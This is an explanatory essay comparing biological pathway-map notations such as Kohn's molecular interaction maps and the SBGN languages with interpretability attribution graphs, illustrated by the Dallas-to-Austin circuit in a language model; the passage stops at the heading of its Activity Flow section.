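# Biological pathway maps and systems biology notation as models for diagrams of neural-network mechanisms

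## What pathway maps and neural-network circuit diagrams show

A pathway map is a diagram of molecules and the reactions or influences that link them, drawn around one biological function, such as the breakdown of sugar or the control of cell division. Biochemists have made these maps for decades, first by hand for textbooks and wall posters and later by computer from databases. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings turn an input into an output, now draw diagrams that look very similar. The boxes in these diagrams stand for patterns of activity in the network instead of molecules, and the arrows lead from the words of a prompt to the word the network produces.

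Biologists and interpretability researchers both draw diagrams because the systems they study are too complex to follow without a picture that omits most of the detail. A cell contains thousands of kinds of interacting molecules, and a large language model has billions of numerical weights. Biologists faced this problem first and now have standard symbols, shared databases and dedicated software for handling it, while interpretability researchers have had only a few years to work on it.

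### One signal through a cell

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a gene is usually a stretch of DNA that encodes such a chain. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up a chemical reaction without being consumed. A kinase is an enzyme that takes a phosphate group from ATP, the molecule that cells use as ready energy, and attaches it to something else, often another protein, in a process called phosphorylation. The phosphate carries negative charge and can bend a protein enough to switch it on or off, or create a spot where another protein can bind. Enzymes called phosphatases remove the phosphate. When two or more proteins bind and stay together as a unit, they form a complex.

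All of this happens in a chain that many human cells use to respond to growth signals. EGF, a small protein outside the cell, binds to its receptor, a larger protein that spans the cell's outer membrane. Two receptors pair up and phosphorylate each other's tails on the inside of the membrane. The phosphates attract a complex of two further proteins, GRB2 and SOS, and SOS switches on a membrane protein called Ras. Ras then draws in RAF, the first of three kinases that act in a row: RAF phosphorylates MEK, and MEK phosphorylates ERK. Some of the ERK moves into the nucleus, where it phosphorylates ELK1, and ELK1 raises the activity of a gene called FOS. On a simple map the whole affair comes out as one line:

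EGF → receptor → GRB2/SOS → Ras → RAF → MEK → ERK → ELK1 → FOS

A change of state passes along that line, but no material travels its length. The phosphate added to ERK comes from ATP, and MEK's own phosphate stays on MEK. Biologists call such a chain a signalling pathway. A metabolic pathway, by contrast, is a series of reactions that turn one small molecule into another. In glycolysis, ten steps convert glucose into pyruvate, which contains the carbon atoms from the glucose. The last arrow of the ERK chain represents gene regulation. ELK1 is a transcription factor, a protein that binds DNA near a gene and changes how often the cell copies that gene into RNA, from which it makes new protein.

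Biologists draw these processes as different networks. According to *Network Visualization for Integrative Bioinformatics* (Kerren and Schreiber, 2014), the nodes in a gene regulatory network represent genes and the edges represent regulation. In a metabolic network, the nodes represent metabolites (the small molecules), enzymes and reactions, and the edges represent consumption and production. Both networks use arrows, but protein interaction networks use plain lines because "MEK binds ERK" and "ERK binds MEK" mean the same thing. Two maps can therefore both be correct when one has an arrow between MEK and ERK and the other has a plain line.

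### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. In each layer of the model, attention moves information between token positions, and a block of artificial neurons called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position separately. Individual neurons make poor boxes in a circuit diagram. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single neuron typically has several unrelated functions, perhaps because the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons.

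Researchers look for features, which are directions or learned units in a network's activations that respond to a recognisable property of the input or output. One feature might be active on passages about Texas law, and another just before the name of a state capital. To find features, researchers train a second network to reproduce the first network's activity using a very large set of units, with a penalty that keeps nearly all of them inactive at any moment. To name a unit, they read the passages on which it is most active.

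A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation that researchers think produces a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces this way of describing networks to the "Circuits" programme of Chris Olah and others in 2020. Researchers later applied it to language models.

A replacement model approximates a neural network by substituting more interpretable components for some of the originals. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes one in which features replace the MLP neurons. For a small 18-layer research model, the largest replacement picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, after the researchers had removed the easy cases. When they study a single prompt, they therefore add the discrepancy back in as "error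 nodes", which nobody can interpret, and freeze the attention patterns at the values they took on that prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but the two models may still reach it in different ways.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how active features influenced one another and the output on a given prompt. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, active features, error nodes and candidate output tokens, and each edge has a number for the direct effect of one node on another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers prune the graph by removing the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output, then manually group features with similar roles into single boxes, called supernodes.

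### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known small example uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly continues with "Austin". We can't tell from the output alone whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or had memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training.

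In its simplified published form, the graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has six boxes of features and one output token:

| Place in the graph | Node | Where its arrows lead |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Dallas | Texas; also a shortcut to "say Austin" |
| Input | state | Texas (some contribution) |
| Input | capital | "say a capital" |
| Intermediate | Texas | "say Austin"; the output Austin |
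| Intermediate | "say a capital" | "say Austin"; the output Austin |
| Intermediate | "say Austin" | the output Austin |
| Output | Austin | |

Both explanations turn out to be partly right. There is a route through Texas, and there is a shortcut that bypasses it.

The names on the boxes are the researchers' judgements, and some of them are less obvious than they look. Each feature in the "Texas" box responds to something narrower than Texas in general, and one is active on text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with this prompt. One feature in the "say Austin" box is active on landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it there because "Austin" is the token it promotes most strongly. The "capital" box includes a feature that responds to phrases for the same idea in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian.

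Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested it in the original model by forcing the features in one box at a time to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Without intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model shifted to other state capitals, giving Albany 34% and Sacramento 33%. Inhibiting the capital features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

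The more convincing test replaced one state's features with another's. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. Georgia features from a prompt about Savannah produced "Atlanta" with 78% probability. Features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire also worked, producing "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople", but they had to be injected at eight times their original activity, compared with twice for the American states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places other than US states fit less naturally into this circuit.

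The Texas step looks solid. Almost any damage might stop a model from answering "Austin", but it is hard to see how damage would make it name the correct capital of another state unless later steps use a representation of the state. The finer structure of the graph has weaker support, because the intervention method guarantees some of the agreement between prediction and result. Up to the layer where the researchers apply the change, direct effects on other features must match the graph, whatever the original model does. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

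### Parts, connections, evidence and readers

The Dallas graph looks much like a map of the ERK chain. Both have named boxes, arrows, a beginning and an end, but the boxes and arrows represent quite different things in the two diagrams.

A protein on a pathway map, such as ERK, is a physical object that one laboratory can purify, weigh and sequence, and another laboratory can check that it has the same one. The features in a circuit diagram come from a training run, and researchers choose how many there will be, which biologists cannot do with human proteins. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained replacement models with totals from 300,000 to 30 million features. Biologists also group proteins under one name. "ERK" on a map usually covers two very similar proteins from separate genes, and "RAF" covers three. But anyone can look up the members of those groups, whereas the contents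 of the Texas box depend on which features the training run happened to yield and which of them a researcher thought belonged together for this one prompt.

Neural-network diagrams define connections more precisely than pathway maps do. The arrows in the ERK chain stand for binding, a change of partner molecule on Ras, phosphate transfer and gene activation, and a reader has to know the biology to tell which is which. Every edge in an attribution graph comes from the same kind of calculation and has a size and a sign. But with attention frozen, the graph can show the information that moved from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved that information rather than some other.

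The evidence behind a pathway map usually comes from many laboratories working over many years on different cell types and sometimes different species. A missing arrow between two proteins may mean that they do not interact or that nobody has looked. Anthropic's researchers could compute every edge of the Dallas graph from a single run, and could repeat the run at will. In exchange, they gave up breadth, since the graph covers only one prompt. It also describes a stand-in for the model rather than the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes.

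A biologist who opens a map of the ERK chain to find out what acts upstream of a protein, or where a drug might block the signal, already knows most of the names on it. The reader of an attribution graph has often just made it, and has to learn what each feature responds to before the arrows can be interpreted. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the two research papers, estimates that this work takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues give a lower estimate of one to two hours for the overall picture, before follow-up tests. They also found the raw graphs of little use without an interactive interface for exploring them.

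Kerren and Schreiber distinguish static maps, which an author draws once and a reader cannot change, from dynamic maps, which software generates on demand from current data. The Dallas example has features of both, because the computer produced a graph for that prompt and people then reduced it by hand to the few boxes in the published figure.

### Anthropic's comparison with biology

Lindsey and colleagues deliberately use the word "biology" in their paper's title. They compare training a language model to evolution, because both are simple processes that produce very intricate mechanisms nobody designed individually. They also compare their tools to microscopes, and their maps of connected features to neuroscientists' wiring diagrams of brains. For general readers, Anthropic writes of an "AI microscope" and "AI biology", and compares suppressing a feature to experiments in which neuroscientists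 use electrical or magnetic currents to alter activity in one part of a brain.

Much of the comparison with biology is an argument for a style of research. Lindsey and colleagues think that interpretability is a young field that still lacks the right abstractions, and that descriptive work helped biology through a similar stage. One can accept this without believing that a model contains anything like an organ or a molecule. They also use the comparison to make a claim about models, proposing that features are the basic units of computation, as cells are the building blocks of living things. They add in a note that this analogy should not be taken too literally, because cells are well defined, while their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy" and changes as the tools improve.

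That warning is more serious for anyone drawing diagrams than its place in a note suggests. A pathway map with a wrong arrow can still show real proteins, and a later experiment can correct the arrow without changing the boxes. In a neural-network diagram, if a feature turns out to be an artefact of the training run, or two features turn out to be one thing split in two, the affected boxes have to be removed along with their arrows.

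Lindsey and colleagues also use a concept from the study of molecular networks. In their Dallas graph, the Dallas features promote Austin both directly and by way of Texas, an arrangement the biologist Uri Alon calls a coherent feedforward loop. In such a loop, which is common in biological systems, one node acts on another both directly and through an intermediate, and the two routes have the same overall sign. The definition needs only nodes, arrows and signs, so it applies to features as readily as to genes. By contrast, the mark on a protein's symbol for a phosphate at a particular site has no direct use here, because features have no such sites. Most of biologists' conventions for drawing networks fall between these two cases, and the question is which depend on chemistry and which would suit any large causal network.

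## What an arrow means in a mechanism diagram

The one-line map of the ERK chain uses the same arrow for several kinds of step, and published diagrams can be much more ambiguous. In one chart of the role of cyclins, proteins that help control cell division, a single symbol has eight different meanings. Biologists have also used nine different symbols for the same meaning across the literature.

In *The Process Diagram*, Kitano, Matsuoka and colleagues examine a typical informal drawing of the kinase cascade that contains ERK. An arrow from Ras to RAF looks like activation, but Ras mainly brings RAF to the cell membrane, where other kinases activate it. Two arrows from ERK to the proteins RSK and c-Myc are meant to show that ERK activates both, but they could also show a complex called ERK splitting into two parts. Another arrow, from RSK to RSK, stands for the protein's move into the nucleus.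 Readers who know the proteins can reject the wrong readings, but nothing in the drawing lets a student or a computer program without that knowledge do so.

An arrow from Ras to RAF could mean that Ras only carries RAF to the membrane or that Ras itself switches RAF on. If the arrow covers both meanings, it doesn't predict whether a RAF protein anchored to the membrane by other means still needs Ras. The anchored protein should need Ras if Ras itself switches RAF on, but not if Ras only carries it there.

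### Lazebnik's broken radio

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) makes the best-known argument for a formal language in biology. Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. His field was publishing about 10,000 papers a year, but he thought researchers understood less as the facts piled up. To find out why, he imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, roughly as many as a reasonably complex signalling pathway has molecules.

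His biologists buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A lucky postdoc finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to the aerial, which is called the Most Important Component until another laboratory finds radios that need a graphite object instead. Once the biologists have catalogued every part and connection, they can replace a part that has visibly burnt out, but they probably can't repair a radio whose adjustable parts are out of tune, because that fault doesn't show in how the parts look or how they are connected.

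A trained repairman could fix the radio, and Lazebnik attributes the difference between repairmen and biologists to language. Circuit diagrams are standard, so any electronics engineer reads them the same way and can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device. They are also quantitative, giving the values of the components as well as the connections between them.

A repairman can use a radio's circuit diagram because engineers drew it when they designed the radio, from parts that interact only through the wires. Lazebnik gives a missing diagram as part of the reason that his own radio remained broken. Nobody designed the cell, so biologists have to infer its diagram from experiments, and proteins can bind to whatever drifts past. Lazebnik dismisses the idea that cells are fundamentally different from engineered objects as "urea syndrome", after the shock two centuries ago when a chemist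 made urea from inorganic materials. People had believed that only a vital force in living things could produce such substances. His comparison fairly answers the claim that cells are beyond formal description, but it doesn't address these practical differences.

His case for standard symbols still holds despite this objection, because people can agree on what a line means whether or not anyone designed the thing they are drawing. The case for numbers is harder to make, since someone has to measure each one.

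Neural networks are a difficult case for the argument. A model's weights and code already form a complete, quantitative description that any machine-learning engineer can read, yet nobody can see from them why the model answers "Austin". Lazebnik assumes that resistors and capacitors are the right parts to reason about. In a neural network, researchers have to find the parts before a standard language for connecting them is much use.

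### Wall charts and Kohn's rules

Biology textbooks had diagrams of molecular processes as early as 1949, according to a short history in *RuleBender*, a paper on modelling software. The style reached its height in the wall charts that the biochemists Donald Nicholson and Gerhard Michal drew by hand. Their arrows lead from the substances a reaction consumes to those it produces, and the first metabolic databases, including EcoCyc and KEGG, copied this convention. It works well for metabolism but is harder to apply to signalling proteins, which can take many forms. A protein with ten sites that can each carry a phosphate or not has 1,024 possible forms, even without counting its binding partners.

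Kurt Kohn, a pharmacologist at the US National Cancer Institute, designed the Molecular Interaction Map (MIM) for this problem. He wanted a diagram that could unambiguously show complexes, modified proteins, and enzymes that other enzymes act on, such as MEK (Kohn 1999, *Molecular Interaction Map of the Mammalian Cell Cycle Control and DNA Repair*).

The first rule is that each named molecule appears in only one place. To find out what acts on ERK, a reader goes to the single ERK symbol and follows its lines. The exceptions are molecules such as GTP, which takes part in many reactions, and sometimes proteins that move to another compartment of the cell.

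MIM gives each protein only one symbol, so it shows the protein's complexes and modified forms as dots on the lines. A line between GRB2 and SOS shows that the two can bind, and a dot on that line, which Kohn calls a node, stands for their complex. Another line can run from that dot to the receptor, and a dot on this second line stands for the complex of all three proteins. A dot on the line for ERK's phosphorylation stands for phosphorylated ERK. If a line has several dots, they all stand for the same complex or modified form.

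Lines can also end on other lines. Phosphorylated MEK speeds up one particular reaction, the addition of phosphates to ERK, so its line ends on the line for that reaction and not on ERK. A line from something that blocks MEK's action can end on MEK's line. Where lines merely cross, the crossing doesn't represent an interaction.

The ends of the lines show the type of interaction. Kohn (2001), in *Molecular interaction maps as information organizers and simulation guides*, gives the definitions, which would apply to the ERK chain as follows:

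| End of the line | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Barbed arrowhead at both ends | Reversible binding | GRB2 binds SOS |
| Barbed arrowhead at one end | Chemical modification of a protein | ERK gains a phosphate |
| Solid arrowhead | Conversion or transport | ERK enters the nucleus |
| Open triangle | Stimulation of a process | EGF promotes the pairing of receptors |
| Open triangle with a bar behind it | Requirement for a process | GRB2 can bind the receptor's tail only if the tail has a phosphate |
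| Bar | Inhibition of a process | A drug blocks MEK's action on ERK |

The notation has one symbol for something that helps a process and another for something the process requires. It also distinguishes AND from OR, so a map can show whether two proteins bind only when both have phosphates or whether a phosphate on either is enough.

Kohn gave his map grid coordinates and an index. The part that covers the cell cycle has 115 molecules and 203 interactions, according to *Challenges for automatically extracting molecular interactions from full-text articles*, which uses the map to test text-mining software. Each interaction has a label that leads to a written note. A reader who finds interaction M4, beside the Myc protein in square C10, can look up Kohn's summary of the evidence and the papers he cites. Labeling each interaction this way may be the most useful of the rules, because it lets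 someone else check the claim behind each line even if the symbol at its end is wrong.

### Heuristic and explicit maps

Biologists often know that three proteins bind without knowing in what order. Kohn therefore allows two kinds of map. A heuristic map shows the known interactions and leaves some details open. An explicit map shows every reaction in a particular model, so a computer can simulate the model.

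Suppose a phosphorylated kinase A adds a phosphate to protein B. A heuristic map can show this with one line from A to B's phosphorylation. An explicit map shows three reactions: A and B bind, and the pair then either separates unchanged or releases A and phosphorylated B. Each reaction has its own rate constant, a number for how fast it goes. A simulation program can use a list of such reactions to calculate how the amount of each substance changes over time.

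Five years later, *Depicting combinatorial complexity with the molecular interaction map notation* (Kohn, Aladjem and colleagues, 2006) revised this account. It treats "explicit" and "heuristic" as different interpretations of the same notation and adds a third, "combinatorial". If one line on a map joins A to B and another joins B to C, the explicit interpretation allows only the pairs A–B and B–C. The combinatorial interpretation also allows A to bind a B that is already bound to C, forming a complex of all three. Under the heuristic interpretation, the pairs can form and the complex of all three is a "maybe".

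The choice makes a large difference on a real map. On a heuristic map of the EGF receptor and its relatives, Kohn and colleagues count at least 16 binding interactions represented by the single line between GRB2 and SOS. GRB2 may be free or already attached to other proteins in various combinations, and SOS may or may not have a phosphate. They conclude that every MIM has to state which interpretation applies. Otherwise, even a reader who knows all the symbols can't tell whether a line stands for one reaction or many.

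### Cook, Kitano and the start of SBGN

Cook et al. (2001), in *A basis for a visual language*, describe a prototype called BioD, which they intended for models that biologists would post and link on the internet. It uses icons for molecules and sites, and arrows for the actions of one on another. One of their examples is Cdk4, a kinase that helps to start cell division. The arrows in the first diagram show what the molecules can do to each other: Cdk4 phosphorylates a protein called RB, a phosphate on Cdk4 turns this ability on, and the inhibitor p15 turns it off. The arrows in a second diagram, which they derive from the first, show what happens on a particular occasion, when the amount of p15 rises and sets off a chain of events.

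Hiroaki Kitano proposed the process diagram in 2003, and his group built it into CellDesigner, a drawing program. In this notation, an arrow between two boxes means that a molecule changes state or moves to a new place. A line ending in a circle connects anything that promotes the change to the arrow rather than to the molecule. A line ending in a bar marks anything that inhibits the change. For example, RAF appears twice, in the main body of the cell and at the membrane, with an arrow between the two and a circle-ended line from Ras to that arrow.

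Kitano and colleagues defend this with an example that "activation" arrows can't fully show. A complex of two proteins, Cdc2 and Cdc13, drives yeast cells into division. Kinases add phosphates to three sites on Cdc2, but the complex stays inactive until another enzyme, Cdc25, removes two of them. If every arrow had to mean activation, only Cdc25's step could have one, and the diagram would not show where the phosphates came from.

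They complain that nobody had written software for drawing MIM efficiently and that it does not show the order of events. MIM leaves out the order because it draws each molecule only once, and a process diagram can show a sequence only by repeating a protein in each of its states. Kohn and colleagues point out that a reader of a process diagram then has to find all the copies of a protein to see everything it does. They also reject Kitano's special mark for an "active" molecule, because a protein can be active in one respect and inactive in another.

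Kitano's notation did not always follow its own rule that an arrow means a change of state. Kitano and colleagues admit that their arrows for transcription (gene to RNA) and translation (RNA to protein) still meant activation, the older usage they had set out to end. They planned new symbols for the next version of CellDesigner.

Mapmakers also disagreed about how many kinds of arrowhead readers can handle. *Conceptual Modeling in Systems Biology Fosters Empirical Findings* criticises MIM for having about twenty symbols, most of them highly specialised, and cites one for moving a protein into the nucleus. That example is unfair, since Kohn uses the same solid arrowhead for transport and chemical conversion, but the complaint has some merit. *A logic-based diagram of signalling pathways central to macrophage activation*, which maps signalling in one kind of immune cell, reports that the map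 was easier to read after its several kinds of arrowhead were replaced with one and the rest of the meaning was moved into small nodes along the lines.

None of these notations became a common standard. Most groups had published a proposal, or built it into their own software, and stopped there. Several founders of the SBGN project, which began in 2005, had already worked on SBML, a file format for exchanging models of biological systems. From that work they had learned that a standard needs a deliberate effort to get its future users to agree. Kohn and Kitano both took part in SBGN, whose three languages include versions of both their notations.

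### Precise maps that nobody can read

Some critics would still object to pathway maps even if everyone agreed on the symbols. In *Graphical Rule-Based Representation of Signal-Transduction Networks*, Faeder, Blinov and Hlavacek (2005) argue that informal maps are easy to follow but ambiguous, while a map precise enough to have a single mathematical meaning may be no easier to understand than a list of reactions. Their main example, a model of a receptor in the immune system, has only four kinds of molecule, but these can combine and change into 354 distinct forms, with 3,680 reactions between them.

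Their own solution is to write rules, each describing one type of interaction and including only the sites that matter to it. The rule "this site binds that one" applies whenever both sites are free, whatever else is attached to the molecules. Ten rules are enough for the receptor model, and a program can work out all the forms and reactions from them.

Kohn, Aladjem and colleagues (2006), in *Molecular Interaction Maps of Bioregulatory Networks*, defend formal maps on different grounds, arguing that drawing by the rules imposes a logical discipline. This is plausible, since anyone deciding where MEK's line ends must first decide whether MEK changes ERK's phosphorylation, its binding or its location. But the discipline helps the person drawing the map, and others still have to read the result, so this does not answer the complaint about lists of reactions.

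The combinatorial interpretation is a better answer. Kohn and colleagues redraw a model of early EGF signalling in which 25 classes of reaction stand for 3,749 individual reactions. Their map fits on a page because one line, much like a rule, can represent a whole class. The reader has to assume that what happens at one site of a protein makes no difference at another unless a symbol indicates that it does. The map will mislead anyone who has not learned such conventions.

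### The weight and sign of an edge

Attribution graphs avoid the kind of ambiguity that Kitano found in the kinase drawing, because one formula defines the edges. For an edge from a source *s* to a target *t*, Ameisen and colleagues define the weight as

*A*(s→t) = *a*(s) × *w*(s→t)

Here *a*(s) is the source's activation, or how strongly it responds on this prompt, and *w*(s→t) is the "virtual weight", the amount the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. The weight is virtual because the original model does not store it as a single number. It sums all the linear routes from the source's output to the target that don't pass through another feature, including routes through attention, which the method freezes.

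The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its preactivation, *h*(t), which is its total input:

*h*(t) = Σ *A*(s→t), summed over all sources *s*

If the total is above the feature's threshold, the feature's activation equals the total. Otherwise, its activation is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has an activation of 6 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so the edge between them has a weight of 3. If "say a capital" contributes 2 and there are no other inputs, the preactivation of "say Austin" is 5.

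The edge weight resembles the second of Cook's diagrams because it measures a source's effect on one occasion. If the same Texas feature were half as active, its edge weight would be half as large. The virtual weight is closer to a standing relation, but not quite one, because it includes the attention patterns from this prompt and can change with the next.

A positive edge raises the target's preactivation and a negative edge lowers it. Feature activations are never negative, so the sign of an edge between two features comes from the virtual weight. An edge to an output token changes the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability by comparing it with other tokens' scores. A source can therefore have a positive edge to "Austin" and still make "Austin" less likely if it raises another city's score more.

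A negative edge in an attribution graph looks like MIM's symbol for inhibition, but the graph leaves out some of the most effective cases of inhibition. It includes only active features, so when negative inputs push a feature below its threshold, the graph omits both the feature and its incoming edges. It can show inhibition only of features that stayed active despite it. In a MIM, a biologist can show that p15 blocks Cdk4 whether or not Cdk4 is active at the time.

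Simplified figures bring back some of the old ambiguity. An arrow between two supernodes stands for the direct effect of one group of features on another. The edges it represents can differ in size and even in sign, which the arrow alone does not show.

### Direct influence, total influence, necessity and sufficiency

An edge in an attribution graph measures direct influence in the replacement model on one prompt, but readers can easily take it to mean something stronger.

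Total influence includes the routes through other features. For example, a source *s* might have a direct edge of +3 to target *t* and also add 4 to the activation of a third feature, which has a virtual weight of −1 to *t*. The indirect route contributes −4, so the total influence of *s* is −1. If a researcher removed *s* and the third feature stayed active, the target's preactivation would rise by 1, even though the arrow from *s* is positive. In the Dallas graph, the Dallas features influence "say Austin" both through a shortcut and through Texas, and no single arrow shows the sum.

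The difference also affects which parts of the graph a reader sees. Ameisen and colleagues count both direct and indirect influence when they prune a graph. A feature can therefore be kept because it influences the answer through many intermediate steps, even though each arrow leaving it shows only the next step.

Whether an input is necessary or sufficient depends on the target's threshold as well as its edges. In the invented example, "say Austin" received 3 from Texas and 2 from "say a capital", for an activation of 5. If its threshold is 4, the feature needs both inputs. If its threshold is 1, either input is enough. A MIM would show the first case as AND and the second as OR, but an attribution graph would have the same edges and the same activation in both.

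Someone with access to the replacement model can look up the threshold to find out what that model needs. Learning what the original model needs requires an experiment on the original model, and the result depends on the kind of experiment. In their Dallas tests, Lindsey and colleagues set the features to negative values, which is a larger change than removing them. The resulting fall in the probability of "Austin" shows that the model can't easily give that answer when those features are negative, but not that it would have failed if they had been absent.

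The test in which California features replaced the Texas ones is closer to a test of sufficiency. The new features were enough to change the answer to "Sacramento" while the prompt still included the request for a state's capital. The test does not show that they would produce "Sacramento" without that request. An arrow with this kind of support means more than one that comes from the formula alone. Numbered notes like those on Kohn's maps could distinguish the two kinds for readers.

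## The three SBGN languages and their levels of detail

The Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN) consists of three diagram languages, each with its own symbols and grammar. Process Description (PD) maps show how molecules change from one state to another. Entity Relationship (ER) maps show each molecule once, with the rules that govern its interactions. Activity Flow (AF) maps show only which activities stimulate or inhibit others. PD descends from Kitano's process diagrams and ER from Kohn's molecular interaction maps (MIM), while AF resembles the arrow diagrams common in papers on signalling.

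The founders of SBGN ranked their aims. Anyone should be free to use the notation, and it should be consistent, unambiguous and able to represent the objects that biologists commonly draw. After these came a small set of easily distinguished symbols, ways to divide a large map into parts, and support for software that draws maps from mathematical models. Some of these aims conflict, because a more precise notation tends to need more symbols. The designers often used text instead of adding symbols. For example, PD uses the same rounded rectangle for proteins and large sugars, and an author can add a label such as "mt:prot" to mark a protein.

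The designers didn't expect to get everything right at once, so they divided the specifications into levels and versions. A level is a set of features that the community considers sufficient for a reasonable range of tasks. A version makes small changes within a level, and maps that follow an older version should stay valid. *Systems biology graphical notation* (Balci, Rougny and colleagues, 2026) gives the current rules for PD, Level 1 Version 2.1. *Specifications of standards in systems and synthetic biology* lists ER Level 1 Version 2.0 and AF Level 1 Version 1.2 as current in 2024. All three languages are still at Level 1, although their first versions came out in the late 2000s.

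### Process Description

A PD map consists mainly of pools and processes. An entity pool is a population of molecules that the map treats as identical, such as all the ERK in the nucleus without phosphates. ERK with a phosphate is a different pool, and so is ERK outside the nucleus. A process turns one or more pools into others. Balci and colleagues compare this to plumbing, with pools as tanks, processes as valves and arcs as pipes. The level in one tank can control the valve between two others, as the amount of MEK controls how fast ERK gains phosphates.

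The current version has these classes of glyph, or symbol:

| Class | Glyphs | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| Entity pool nodes | Simple chemical, macromolecule, nucleic acid feature, complex, multimer, unspecified entity, perturbing agent, empty set | Populations of molecules, outside influences such as heat, and sources or sinks beyond the map |
| Container | Compartment | Places such as the nucleus |
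| Process nodes | Process, association, dissociation, omitted process, uncertain process, phenotype | Changes of state or place, binding, separation, and results such as muscle contraction |
| Flux arcs | Consumption, production | What enters and leaves a process |
| Modulation arcs | Stimulation, catalysis, necessary stimulation, inhibition, modulation | Influences on a process; "modulation" covers effects whose direction is unknown or varies |
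| Logical operators | AND, OR, NOT, equivalence | Combinations of influences, and groups of similar pools |
| Auxiliary units | State variable, unit of information, subunit, clone marker, submap terminal | Details attached to other glyphs |
| Other glyphs | Submap, tag, annotation, logic arc, equivalence arc | Hidden parts of a map, notes, and the links that operators and submaps need |

Balci and colleagues write that there are six modulation arcs, but they list and define only five.

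A state variable is a small capsule on the edge of a molecule's symbol. The text "P@T", for example, means a phosphate at a site named T. An author who shows a state variable on one form of a protein must also show it on every other form of that protein on the map.

The grammar also has rules for combining influences. Each process has an underlying rate, which stimulations raise and inhibitions lower. If several influences act on the same process, their effects multiply. Influences that act separately need separate process nodes, and their effects add up. A process can have only one catalysis arc, because two enzymes that catalyze the same change do so in independent reactions. Two kinases that can each phosphorylate ERK therefore need two process nodes. PD has no notation for rate constants, but these rules make a map closer to a set of equations than it appears to be.

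Most pools appear only once on a map, but ATP takes part in so many reactions that lines from a single symbol would cross many others, so authors usually draw several copies. A dark band along the bottom of a symbol, called the clone marker, shows that the same pool also appears elsewhere. On proteins and other molecules that can have state variables, the band needs a label, because it is hard to see at a glance whether two symbols with many variables are identical. Balci and colleagues advise authors to clone sparingly. Copies can reduce the number of crossing lines, but they also break up the network, so the reader has to piece it back together.

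PD can show why a step is missing from a map. An omitted process, a square with two slanted lines, stands for any number of steps that the author knows about but has left out. For example, one such square could connect ERK without phosphates to ERK with two, with a stimulation arc directly from EGF. An uncertain process, a square with a question mark, stands for steps that may not exist. A submap is a box that hides part of the map, which the reader can find on another page or open with a click. Named terminals on the box match tags on the hidden map, so the reader can follow a molecule from one to the other. In one example, Balci and colleagues put the whole kinase cascade that ends in ERK into a single box.

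An informal map would probably use the same plain arrow in all these cases. The glyphs let a reader tell steps that were shortened for brevity from steps that are uncertain, but only where the author has drawn something. PD has no glyph for an interaction that somebody looked for and didn't find, so a blank space between two proteins is still ambiguous.

Some ordinary biology doesn't fit PD. Each pool has to belong to one compartment, but the EGF receptor spans the cell membrane. Even if an author draws the receptor across the membrane, the underlying data will assign it to one side. Compartments also can't split or merge, so a dividing cell is awkward to draw. Balci and colleagues leave both problems to a future level.

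### Entity Relationship

Sorokin, Le Novère and colleagues (2015), in *Systems Biology Graphical Notation*, suggest reading an ER map as a list of independent rules. An entity symbol marked "ERK" covers every ERK molecule, whatever its state. Statements, which can be true or false, describe what may happen to these molecules. An assignment gives a value to a state variable, for example by marking a site as phosphorylated, and an interaction joins two or more entities. A black dot on a statement's line, called an outcome, represents the cases where the statement is true, much like the dots on a MIM.

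Influences start from entities or outcomes and end on statements or other influences. Each is read as a fixed "if" sentence. A stimulation from an entity E to a relationship R means that if E exists, R becomes stronger or more likely. A necessary stimulation means that R takes place only if E exists, and an absolute inhibition means that if E exists, R never takes place. Because the readings are regular, Sorokin and colleagues expect that people could use formal logic to find contradictions in a map.

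Each relationship on an Entity Relationship (ER) map can be read as the conclusion of one experiment. A biologist can add a new paper's finding as one more line without changing the others. On a Process Description (PD) map, a newly discovered phosphorylation site changes every symbol for that protein and may double the number of symbols.

The independence of the rules is a problem when several things have to happen together. Suppose an enzyme C turns A into B, the kind of conversion that makes up almost all of metabolism. An author might draw one influence from C that removes A and another that creates B, but because the two are independent, the map would allow B to appear while A remained. Version 2 of ER solves this with an influence arc that splits into branches to show that the effects happen at the same time. This is clumsier than PD, which shows the same conversion with two arcs and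 a square.

ER maps also leave out the order of events. They have a symbol for a delay between a cause and its effect, but no beginning or end. To work out a sequence, a reader has to choose a starting situation and check which rules apply.

### Activity Flow

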